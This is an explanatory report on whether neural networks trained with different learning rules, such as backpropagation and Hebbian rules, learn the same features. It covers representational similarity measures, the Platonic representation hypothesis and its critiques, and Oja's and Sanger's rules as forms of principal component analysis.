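# Do different learning rules converge on the same abstractions?

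## What does it mean to ask whether learning rules converge?

A learning rule is the procedure by which a network changes its connections in response to data. Most modern artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the gradients. Brains very probably use a different rule or a mixture of rules, and researchers have devised many others, some loosely modelled on biology. Given the same experience, systems with different learning rules might all learn the same features of the world, or what they learn might depend partly on the rule.

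In this report, learning rules converge when the learners that use them arrive at the same features. Engineers also say that training has converged when the weights have more or less stopped changing, but two networks can both converge in that sense and still learn different features.

### Units, features and abstractions

For example, a network might sort photographs by whether they contain a tree. It consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activity. Units are joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength and sign. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The first layer of units holds the brightness of the pixels, the last layer holds the classification, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

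When a network receives a photograph of an oak, each hidden unit takes some value, and the pattern of these values is the network's representation of the photograph. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the representation, responds to. For example, one unit might become active whenever a dark vertical stripe appears in the left half of the picture. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of many units, and it can respond to a property, such as leafy texture, that no single unit responds to by itself.

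An abstraction is a low-dimensional summary that keeps what matters for predicting other things and drops the rest. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of a gear. It contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, a person who knows that an object is a tree can predict that it has roots and will stand in the same place tomorrow, without knowing where any of its leaves are. Many features don't meet this definition. If all the tree photographs came from one photographer who stamps a watermark in the corner, a unit that detects the watermark is very useful for the sorting task but summarises nothing about trees.

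Networks can give the same correct answers using different features. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, point out that a network with many hidden units has spare capacity, so many different hidden representations can perform the same task. One network might sort the photographs by trunks and branching and another by patches of green, and both could get the same score. Any test of convergence therefore has to measure how similar the networks' internal representations are.

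### Credit assignment and backpropagation

Suppose the network labels a lamp post as a tree. Thousands of weights contributed to the mistake, and the credit assignment problem is to determine which of them should change, in which direction and by how much. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, illustrate it with a child learning to name letters, whose mistake may come from faulty connections in visual areas, speech areas, the associative areas between them, or all three.

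Gradient descent starts from an objective, a quantity that learning is meant to improve, such as the error between the network's output and the correct label. Each weight has a slope, which is how steeply the error rises or falls when that weight changes very slightly. The gradient is the list of these slopes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with more photographs. Measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight, but backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass.

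A toy version with three units in a chain shows the steps. The input unit has activity 1 because the picture contains a dark upright stripe. It feeds a hidden unit through a weight of 0.5, and the hidden unit feeds the output through a weight of 0.8. With no curve applied, the hidden activity is 0.5 and the output is 0.4. The picture shows a tree, so the target is 1 and the output error is 0.6. The backward sweep multiplies the output error by the weight between the hidden unit and the output, which gives the hidden unit an error of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Each weight then changes by a step size of 0.1 times the activity of the sending unit times the error of the receiving unit. The second weight grows by 0.03 and the first by 0.048. On the same picture, the output would now be about 0.455, which is closer to 1.

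If the stripe had been a lamp post, the target would have been 0 and the output error −0.4. The hidden error would then have been −0.32, and the first weight would have shrunk by 0.032. So the same stripe can raise or lower the weight, depending on its label.

### The Hebbian idea and local rules

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a simpler principle, which later writers summarized as "cells that fire together, wire together". *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* (2025) traces the first experimental support to slices of hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, where joint activity on the two sides of a connection strengthened it. The simplest Hebbian rule multiplies the activity of the sending unit by the activity of the receiving unit, without using an error. In the toy chain, the first weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for both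 the tree and the lamp post. The rule strengthens connections between whatever occurs together in the input. On its own, it would make the weights grow without limit, so working versions also limit their size.

This rule is also local, meaning that it changes a connection using only signals available there, in this case the activities of the two connected units. Many local rules are not Hebbian. A local rule may weaken connections between units that are active together, or use a chemical signal that reaches many synapses (the junctions between neurons) at once. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2026) treats locality as a basic constraint on any physical network, including brains and computer chips built to imitate neurons.

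### Why brains probably do not run backpropagation literally

Backpropagation breaks the locality constraint. In the toy chain, the change to the first weight depended on 0.8, the strength of a connection further along, and a real synapse has no evident access to that number. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) credits Stephen Grossberg with naming this the weight transport problem. It also reports Francis Crick's observation that backpropagation, at face value, would need information to travel rapidly back along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Some transport in that direction does exist, but it is orders of magnitude slower than forward signalling and far too slow for backpropagation.

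A second set of connections could carry the errors back instead, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would predict but still often missing, and that even a complete set would need some way to match their strengths. They also note that an outside program computes the errors in an artificial network, whereas a brain would need neurons or parts of neurons to represent them. They add that backpropagation needs to calculate how a small change in a unit's input alters its output, which is not well defined for real neurons because they send spikes, or all-or-nothing pulses.

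The timing is also awkward. According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), the backward sweep cannot start until the forward sweep has finished, the network has to store all its activities in the meantime, and for data that unfold over time it has to record its past states and work back through them. The survey treats locality as the most restrictive constraint.

These objections apply to the algorithm as computers run it. They do not rule out that the brain reaches a similar result by other means, and Whittington and Bogacz wrote their review largely to argue that it could. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, think the idea is worth keeping because researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. They argue that if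 the cortex has error signals, it presumably uses them.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. They trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using the activity of two small groups of neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards the rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. Signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, had opposite signs in the two groups, as expected of a teaching signal tailored to each neuron. Suppressing those signals disrupted learning. But the signals followed the change in the error, whereas classical backpropagation would use the error itself. The team also leaves open whether, or how much, the signals drive changes in synapses, and how the brain assigns credit is still unknown.

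Hebb's principle is not a literal description of how the brain learns either. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a newly identified form of plasticity that may help the brain learn across several seconds, which is too long for neurons to count as firing together. Comparing a Hebbian network with a backpropagation network therefore means comparing two models, neither of which literally describes the brain.

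### Five things that can differ between two learners

*Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a paper on altered states of consciousness, names four design choices that researchers vary when they use neural networks as models of the brain: the objective, the architecture, the learning rule and the training data. Comparisons of learning rules also need to account for the settings of each training run and for chance variation between runs.

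| What differs | What it is | In the tree example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The inputs from which the system learns | Photographs of forests, or of city streets |
| Objective | The quantity that learning tries to improve | Correct labels, or an accurate reconstruction of the photograph |
| Architecture | The units and the connections they may have | Two hidden layers or ten; units that cover a small patch or the whole picture |
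| Learning rule | The procedure that changes the weights | Backpropagation with gradient descent, or a Hebbian rule |
| Optimiser settings and random seed | The size and schedule of the steps; the chance starting weights and order of examples | A step size of 0.1 or 0.01; one draw of starting weights or another |

People often confuse the learning rule with the objective because certain pairs usually occur together. Backpropagation is usually used with labels (supervised learning) and Hebbian rules without them (unsupervised learning). Suppose a researcher trains one network on the tree photographs by backpropagation, with labels, and another on the same photographs by a Hebbian rule, without labels. The first network ends up with a unit that responds to trees, and the second with a unit that responds to bright sky above dark ground. Only the first network's objective required it to separate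 trees from lamp posts. Because the comparison changed both the rule and the objective, either could explain why the features differ.

A third network, trained by backpropagation to reconstruct each photograph from its hidden layer without labels, would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the learning rule. If it also picks out sky and ground, the labels made the difference. If it picks out trees, the rule becomes a more likely cause. That result wouldn't settle the question, because a Hebbian rule may have an implicit objective that differs from reconstruction.

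### The ideal experiment

The ideal experiment changes only the learning rule. Every network has the same architecture, initial random weights and objective, and receives the same photographs in the same order. The researcher repeats the experiment from several random starts, because networks trained with the same rule also differ somewhat, and a difference between rules means little unless it is larger than the differences within each rule. An untrained network with the same initial weights serves as a baseline, showing which features the architecture supplies before any learning.

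Cao and colleagues came close to this design. They used one small network with 32 hidden units and one small data set, in which eight objects such as oak and pine each have some of fifteen properties, such as having roots or being able to fly. Each object has its own input unit, so the inputs make an oak no more similar to a pine than to a bird. If the hidden layer represents the oak as more similar to the pine, that similarity has to come from the properties the network is learning to predict. Two parameters set the learning rule. One controls how strongly the output layer feeds back to the hidden layer during learning, and the other adds a Hebbian or an anti-Hebbian term. The rule approaches gradient descent as both parameters approach zero, and other settings give other well-known rules.

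Even here, the learning rule and the objective are not fully separate. Pure Hebbian learning does not use a target and cannot reduce the error to zero by itself, so Cao and colleagues always combined it with an error-driven term. This let them train every network on the same task, but they never tested a Hebbian rule alone.

With larger networks, more differences besides the learning rule enter the comparison. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) applied four rules to the same image network and included an untrained baseline. (Leutenegger has since reported that the result in the title does not hold up under other reasonable choices of analysis.) Nominally, only the rule varied. But one of the four, a rule based on spike timing, trained its feature-detecting layers without labels, while backpropagation trained the final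 layers on top of them. Two of the rules also started from random weights about 2.4 times as large as the others'.

The networks also differed in accuracy. After 40 passes each through the training images, one set scored between 38.8% and 75.0% on new images, with backpropagation scoring highest. A difference in features between two such networks might reflect the learning rule, or only that one network had learned more. Stopping each network at the same accuracy would avoid this problem, but the networks would then have had different amounts of training. Neither comparison is neutral, so a careful study would report both.

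### Why the answer matters

Wentworth's statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. Wentworth also hypothesizes that a wide variety of "cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same summaries. This term is broader than "architecture" in the table above because it covers minds and learning systems in general, including those with different learning rules.

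That makes varying the learning rule a natural way to test the claim. If changing only the rule gives a network different abstractions, then the structure of the world alone does not determine them. Agreement is harder to interpret. Two rules may produce the same abstractions because the world favours certain features, or because both networks had the same wiring and labels, so the five-way separation has to come first.

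Wentworth's interest in the hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People care about things like trees and other people, not arrangements of particles, so an AI system with a matching concept of "tree" would be much easier to direct. *Hebbian Natural Abstractions* (2022), a series by Sam and Jan, asks why people understand one another's word "tree" so easily, and whether an artificial intelligence or an alien would share the concept. The series uses a Hebbian rule as a simple and plausible, though admittedly imperfect, model of how the brain learns without supervision. If concepts depend heavily on the learning rule, an argument based on Hebbian learning in brains may not apply to machines that learn by gradient descent.

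The same dependence matters for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. If features come mostly from the data and the task, a catalogue of what one backpropagation-trained network detects is a fair first guess at what to look for in a network trained with another rule, or in an animal's visual cortex. If the learning rule shapes features strongly, researchers would have to check the catalogue against each new kind of learner before trusting it.

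## How can one tell whether two learners have found the same features?

Suppose two networks differ only in their learning rule, and each produces a list of 32 hidden activities when given a photograph of an oak. Comparing the lists number by number is not much use. If unit 7 responds to bark in one network, unit 19 may do so in the other, or the other network may spread the same information over a dozen units. The researcher therefore has to decide which differences matter before measuring anything. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise argues that nobody can assess the best-known claim of convergence until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which representations count as equivalent.

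### Five levels of sameness

Two learners can be the same in behaviour, in linearly readable information, in geometry, in individual features or in algorithm.

Two learners behave the same if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The network that sorts photographs by trunks and the one that sorts them by patches of green could match at this level, as long as no photograph shows a bare winter tree, which has a trunk but no green leaves.

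To test whether two hidden layers contain the same information, researchers use linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a property from a representation. If probes can read the same properties from both layers, the layers contain the same linearly readable information. A layer can also contain information that a linear probe can't read. For example, if two units' activities are always 1 or −1, the activities determine whether the units match, but no weighted sum of the two separates the matching cases from the others, so a linear probe fails.

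Two learners share the same geometry if they place the stimuli at the same relative distances from one another. For example, both might place an oak close to a pine and far from a lamp post, in the same proportions. They share the same individual features if their units match one to one, so that a unit that responds to bark in one learner has a counterpart in the other. They share an algorithm if they go through the same steps to reach the answer.

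Some of these levels imply others. If the units pair off exactly, the distances agree, because reordering the units changes no distance. If the distances agree, the linear information agrees too, because one representation is then a rotated, flipped or shifted copy of the other, and a linear probe can adjust for that. The converse is false in both cases. None of these three kinds of agreement implies matching behaviour, since two networks can have identical hidden layers and process them differently afterwards.

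A match at one layer doesn't establish a common algorithm either. Two programs can start with the same list of names and end with the same sorted list, even if one swaps neighbours and the other splits and merges. Conversely, networks can differ in geometry and still share an algorithm. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, on three tasks. Within each task, two common similarity measures grouped the networks by architecture. This shows that their geometry differed, but not whether they solved the task by different steps.

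### A case with two units

Suppose a network has two hidden units. The activity of one, *a*, measures how strongly a dark upright stripe appears in the picture, and the activity of the other, *b*, measures leafy texture. A second network has two units with activities (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. If two pictures differ by *p* in stripe and by *q* in texture, their squared distance is *p*² + *q*² in the first network. In the second it is (*p* + *q*)²/2 + (*p* − *q*)²/2, which also equals *p*² + *q*², so the distance between any two pictures is the same in both networks.

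Someone who inspected single units would nevertheless report different features. The original network has a stripe unit and a leaf unit. The other network has one unit that responds to stripes and leaves alike, and another whose activity rises for stripes and falls for leaves. A probe can still recover *a* from these two units by adding their activities and dividing by √2.

In a network with the activities (10*a*, *b*), each unit still responds to the same property as in the original, and a probe can recover *a* by dividing by ten, but the distances have changed. For example, suppose a picture of an empty sky has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, a lamp post has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a hedge has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. In the original network, the lamp post is nearest to the sky, at distance 1, and the hedge is at distance 2. In the stretched network, the lamp post is at distance 10, so the hedge is nearest.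 Matching units therefore guarantee matching geometry only if their activities also have the same scale.

### Three ways to measure similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, tests whether two systems place the same stimuli at similar distances from each other. The researcher presents the stimuli to both systems, measures the distance between every pair in each, and correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. In the example, the distances for sky and post, sky and hedge, and post and hedge are 1, 2 and 2.24 in the original network and 10, 2 and 10.2 in the stretched one. The first two distances swap ranks, so the rank correlation is 0.5. When it uses ranks, RSA ignores any distortion that keeps all the distances in the same order.

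Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities. The researcher subtracts each unit's average activity, then multiplies the activity patterns for two stimuli unit by unit and adds up the products. Doing this for every pair of stimuli gives a square table for each system, *K* for one and *L* for the other. The score is

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

with each sum running over all the entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Both CKA and RSA ignore rotations and uniform scaling, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) notes, but CKA also depends on the sizes of the similarities, and the directions in which activity varies most dominate the result.

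Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the most information. For each stimulus, the researcher finds the *k* closest other stimuli in each system and divides the number that appear in both sets by *k*. The score is the average of this fraction over all the stimuli. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or on their order within the set.

| Compared with (*a*, *b*) | Linear probe recovers *a* and *b* | RSA | CKA | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 |
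|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (10*a*, *b*) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Perhaps a measure should not penalise the stretched network. The next layer can undo any reversible linear change by adjusting its weights, so the stretch need not affect what the network does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) rejected this argument in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They proved that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change cannot distinguish between representations once each has as many independent directions as there are stimuli, which is often true of wide networks. They also argued that scale is informative, because networks trained from different random starts vary most along similar directions, and gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its input varies most.

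That last argument depends on gradient descent. Another learning rule might amplify different directions, and the CKA score between two networks would then be low even if a probe could read the same properties from both. A low CKA score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that two rules found different features; the networks also need to be probed.

High scores also need to be compared with chance, because unrelated systems can agree by luck. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* stimuli. With three pictures and *k* = 1, that is 0.5, so the stretched network's 0.67 is not much higher than chance. For CKA, the chance level depends on the networks being compared.

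### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the world outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a sufficiently capable network recovers the structure of the world that produced them.

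Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by how much their ten nearest neighbours overlapped for each of 1,000 images. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more similar to one another, while the weak models varied. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They tested whether pictures that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model. The overlap was higher for language models that were better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and complete overlap is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

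"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The paper proves a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world, using networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. At the optimum, the similarity of two representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If pictures and words each correspond one to one with the underlying events, that ratio is the same for both, so both learners end up with the same similarities.

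The proof assumes that observations lose no information, but captions leave some out. It also assumes that the learner reaches the optimum of an objective, so it doesn't cover learning rules that settle elsewhere or have no such objective.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only "a very weak trend", and then turned to nearest neighbours. They argue that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it means they have evidence only about neighbours for a hypothesis about the whole representation.

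### How much of the agreement comes from network size?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, wider networks score higher because CKA rises as the number of units grows relative to the number of stimuli, even for random, unrelated representations. Second, deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

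To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each picture went with a random one, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times showed what scores chance can produce. They set the calibrated score to zero unless the real score exceeded 95% of the shuffled scores, and rescaled it so that perfect agreement still scored 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

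A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenges the correction. It shows that the shuffled scores used to set the chance level tend to follow the layers that vary in the most directions. These may not be the layers that agree best. As models grow, the chance level can rise faster than the real score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, which had only three sizes to compare, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They regard global convergence as an open question, and their results support that.

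The neighbour trend can also depend on how the activities are prepared. In another family, BLOOMZ, larger models had higher CKA and higher neighbour overlap at the middle layer when Shi and colleagues prepared the activities as Huh and colleagues had. With a simpler normalisation, both trends reversed. Leutenegger's comparison of networks with the visual cortex was similarly fragile.

### Neighbours, distances and fine detail

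Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which stimuli are close, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. They built a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances by linking all the stimuli in each system into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length that connects them all, and counting the links that both trees share. They then took distances into account by giving a shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance differed between the two systems.

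On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was above chance in every pair and rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. Both scores fell when distances also had to agree. Under a tolerant setting, the neighbour score kept 86% of its value and the tree score 83%, but each kept about 6% when the setting was a hundred times stricter. Some of this drop is automatic because a stricter test always produces lower scores, but the rise with model size also flattened. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations at both scales and much less on distances.

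Their evidence for the global half is weaker than it looks, because the overlap between trees mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those the trees share. The remaining links agree more often than they would by chance, but no trend with size has been established.

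Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their model, each object has a few attributes out of a very large number, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. The attributes belong to the object, but their weights depend on the network and its training. Objects that share many attributes therefore end up close together in any good network, while the exact distances vary with the weights. This fails if a network weights one attribute vastly more than another, as the stretched network does with its stripes. In support of the model, they found that features extracted with sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many rarely active parts, often match better across models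 than the raw activities do.

Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in a larger collection. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. In the larger collection, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

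When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, the overlap held steady. If *k* is fixed, the nearest neighbors get closer together as the collection grows, so part of the fall in overlap reflects a finer test, as Shi and colleagues stress. The finer test doesn't lower every score, since in their measurements the overlap between language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed as the collection grew. Vision and language models share broad categories but differ in which items within them are most similar.

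A single neighbour score on a thousand images could therefore miss a large difference between learning rules. For example, two rules might both separate trees from cars but arrange the trees quite differently.

### When do networks become similar?

If networks agree because a hard task leaves few good solutions, their similarity should grow as their accuracy improves. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla tested this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025) on four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They trained copies from different random starts and compared them after each pass through the training images. Nearly all the eventual similarity appeared within the first pass, well before accuracy peaked. The earliest layers were already similar before training and changed little.

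Kapoor and colleagues take this as evidence that shared images, architecture and early training dynamics produce the similarity, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. The timing counts against the explanation based on hard tasks. But networks learn a great deal in one pass through a large image collection, and the study did not measure when during that pass the similarity arose. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task. Since every network used the same kind of learning rule, the experiment cannot separate the influence of the images from that of gradient descent's early steps.

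The same study is one of the few to test individual features as well as geometry. It compared networks in three ways, allowing any linear map between them, then only rotations and reflections, and then only a reordering of the units. Rotations and reflections matched the networks nearly as well as arbitrary linear maps did, so most of the shared linear information came with shared geometry. Reordering did worse, but still far better than chance. Kapoor and colleagues also rotated one network's activities at random, which preserves every distance but scrambles what each unit responds to, as in the two-unit case. In one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this lowered the best unit-by-unit score of any layer from 0.80 to 0.56. So convolutional networks share some features at the level of single units. Random rotation had no such effect in vision transformers,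 a different architecture, whose runs agreed in geometry but not in individual units.

### The missing variable

Almost none of this work varies the learning rule. Of the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, one had random weights and the other 77 were standard deep networks of the kind that engineers train by backpropagation. The language models were also of this kind, and the later studies mostly reuse the same models. The models differ in data, objective, architecture and size, so their agreement is evidence about those factors, but it cannot show that a Hebbian rule, or a brain, would learn the same features.

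The closest thing to an exception is an experiment by Shi and colleagues on linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it using only weighted sums. The output weights can undo any reversible linear change to the hidden layer, so hidden layers (*a*, *b*) and (10*a*, *b*) could reconstruct the input equally well. Shi and colleagues proved that under idealised gradient descent the random starting weights determine which of these equivalent versions a network learns, and that more data doesn't change this. In their test of plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size agreed closely on distances, on neighbours or by CKA, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. When they added weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, pairs of runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. With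 enough data, the linearly readable information agreed with or without weight decay.

The effect was weaker in larger image networks, where runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the team's prediction. Still, in the autoencoder, a small change to the training procedure determined whether two learners shared a geometry, even though both versions used gradient descent on the same kind of data.

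## What does a Hebbian rule learn, and when does gradient descent learn the same?

In a linear network, each unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Such networks are too simple to recognise a tree, but we can work out by hand what a learning rule does to them. In these networks, a Hebbian rule and gradient descent learn nearly the same thing when neither uses labels, but they can learn completely different things when only gradient descent uses them.

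### A single Hebbian unit

Suppose a unit has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the brightnesses of two neighbouring pixels, measured so that each averages zero over all the photographs. The output is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, or *y* = *w*·*x* for short. The plain Hebbian rule changes the weights by Δ*w* = η*yx*, where η is the step size.

Replacing *y* with *w*·*x* gives an average weight change of η*Cw*, where *C* is the covariance matrix, a table of the average product of each pair of inputs. Let *C* be [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Each pixel has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together.

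Multiplying by *C* changes the direction of most weight vectors, but it only scales the eigenvectors of *C*. Here, (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), and (1, −1) stays (1, −1). The scaling factors, 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is also the variance of the unit's output when the weight vector has length 1 and points along the corresponding eigenvector.

With a step size of 0.1, an average step multiplies the part of the weights along (1, 1) by 1.3 and the part along (1, −1) by 1.1. Weights that start at (1, 0) reach about (8.2, 5.6) after ten steps and (98.4, 91.7) after twenty. Their direction approaches (1, 1), but their length grows without limit. The length also grows in other examples, because each step adds at least 2η*y*², which is never negative, to the squared length.

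Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, found a rule that keeps the direction and stops the growth. Oja started from a Hebbian step followed by dividing the weights by their length, and showed that for small steps this is nearly the same as

Δ*w* = η*y*(*x* − *yw*).

The first part, η*yx*, is the Hebbian term. The second part, −η*y*²*w*, shrinks every weight, and does so faster when the output is strong. The rule is local, because each connection's update depends only on its own input, its own weight and the unit's output.

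The two parts balance on average when *Cw* equals *w* times the average of *y*², which requires *w* to be an eigenvector of *C* with length 1. In the example, the weights (0.707, 0.707) give *y*² an average of 3, so growth and decay are both 3 × 0.707 = 2.12 for each weight. Growth and decay also balance at (0.707, −0.707), but this balance is unstable, because a small nudge towards (1, 1) grows at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. At (0.707, 0.707), a small change in direction dies out at the same rate. Oja proved that the weights settle on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or its negative, unless they start exactly at right angles to it or another direction has the same eigenvalue. The step size has to shrink over time, or the weights keep jittering.

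The trained unit's output is the first principal component of the data, which is the weighted sum with the largest variance when the weight vector has length 1. For the two pixels, this is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2, which measures their overall brightness and has a variance of 3, compared with 2 for either pixel alone.

### Several components

Giving a layer more units and applying Oja's rule to each separately achieves nothing, because they all find the same component. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, put the units in order and let each one learn from what the earlier ones leave over. Unit *i* changes its weights by

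Δ*w*ᵢ = η*y*ᵢ(*x* − Σ *y*ₖ*w*ₖ),

where the sum runs over units 1 to *i*. The first unit follows Oja's rule. Once it has learned the brightness of the pixel pair, subtracting its contribution removes all the variation along (1, 1). Only the variation along (1, −1) is left, so the second unit learns the difference between the pixels. Sanger proved that, from random starting weights and with suitably shrinking steps, the units learn the leading principal components in order of variance.

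Sanger trained eight such units on 8 × 8 blocks of pixels from one photograph. After 2,048 examples, the eight outputs could be stored in 23 bits per block instead of the original 512, and the reconstructed picture had an error equal to 4.3% of the image's variance. The same weights also worked for a photograph of a dog that was not in the training data, although Sanger used 35 bits per block there. The components therefore reflected statistics that the two photographs share.

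The subtraction makes the rule less biologically plausible. In Sanger's local version, each output unit inhibits the inputs through backward connections, which must always have the same strengths as the forward ones. This is a small version of the weight transport problem, which is one reason to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation.

### Gradient descent without labels

A rule can be both Hebbian and a form of gradient descent. Oja's rule is close to gradient descent on a reconstruction error. If the unit reconstructs its input *x* by sending its output *y* back through its weights *w*, the reconstruction is *yw* and half its squared error is ½|*x* − *yw*|². With *y* held fixed, one step of gradient descent on this error is exactly Oja's rule. The full gradient also includes the effect of the weights on *y*, but that part is zero once the weights have length 1. *Convergence Analysis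 for Principal Component Flows* (Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov, 2001) proved that the averaged form of Oja's rule, along with several related rules, is a gradient flow, which is gradient descent or ascent with infinitely small steps.

The usual comparison is with a linear autoencoder, which has separate weights for encoding the input in a small hidden layer and for reconstructing it. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) showed that, with *p* hidden units, the error is lowest when the network keeps exactly the variation along the first *p* principal components, which span the principal subspace. Every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle, from which the error falls in some direction. Gradient descent may slow down near a saddle, but there is no worse local minimum to trap it.

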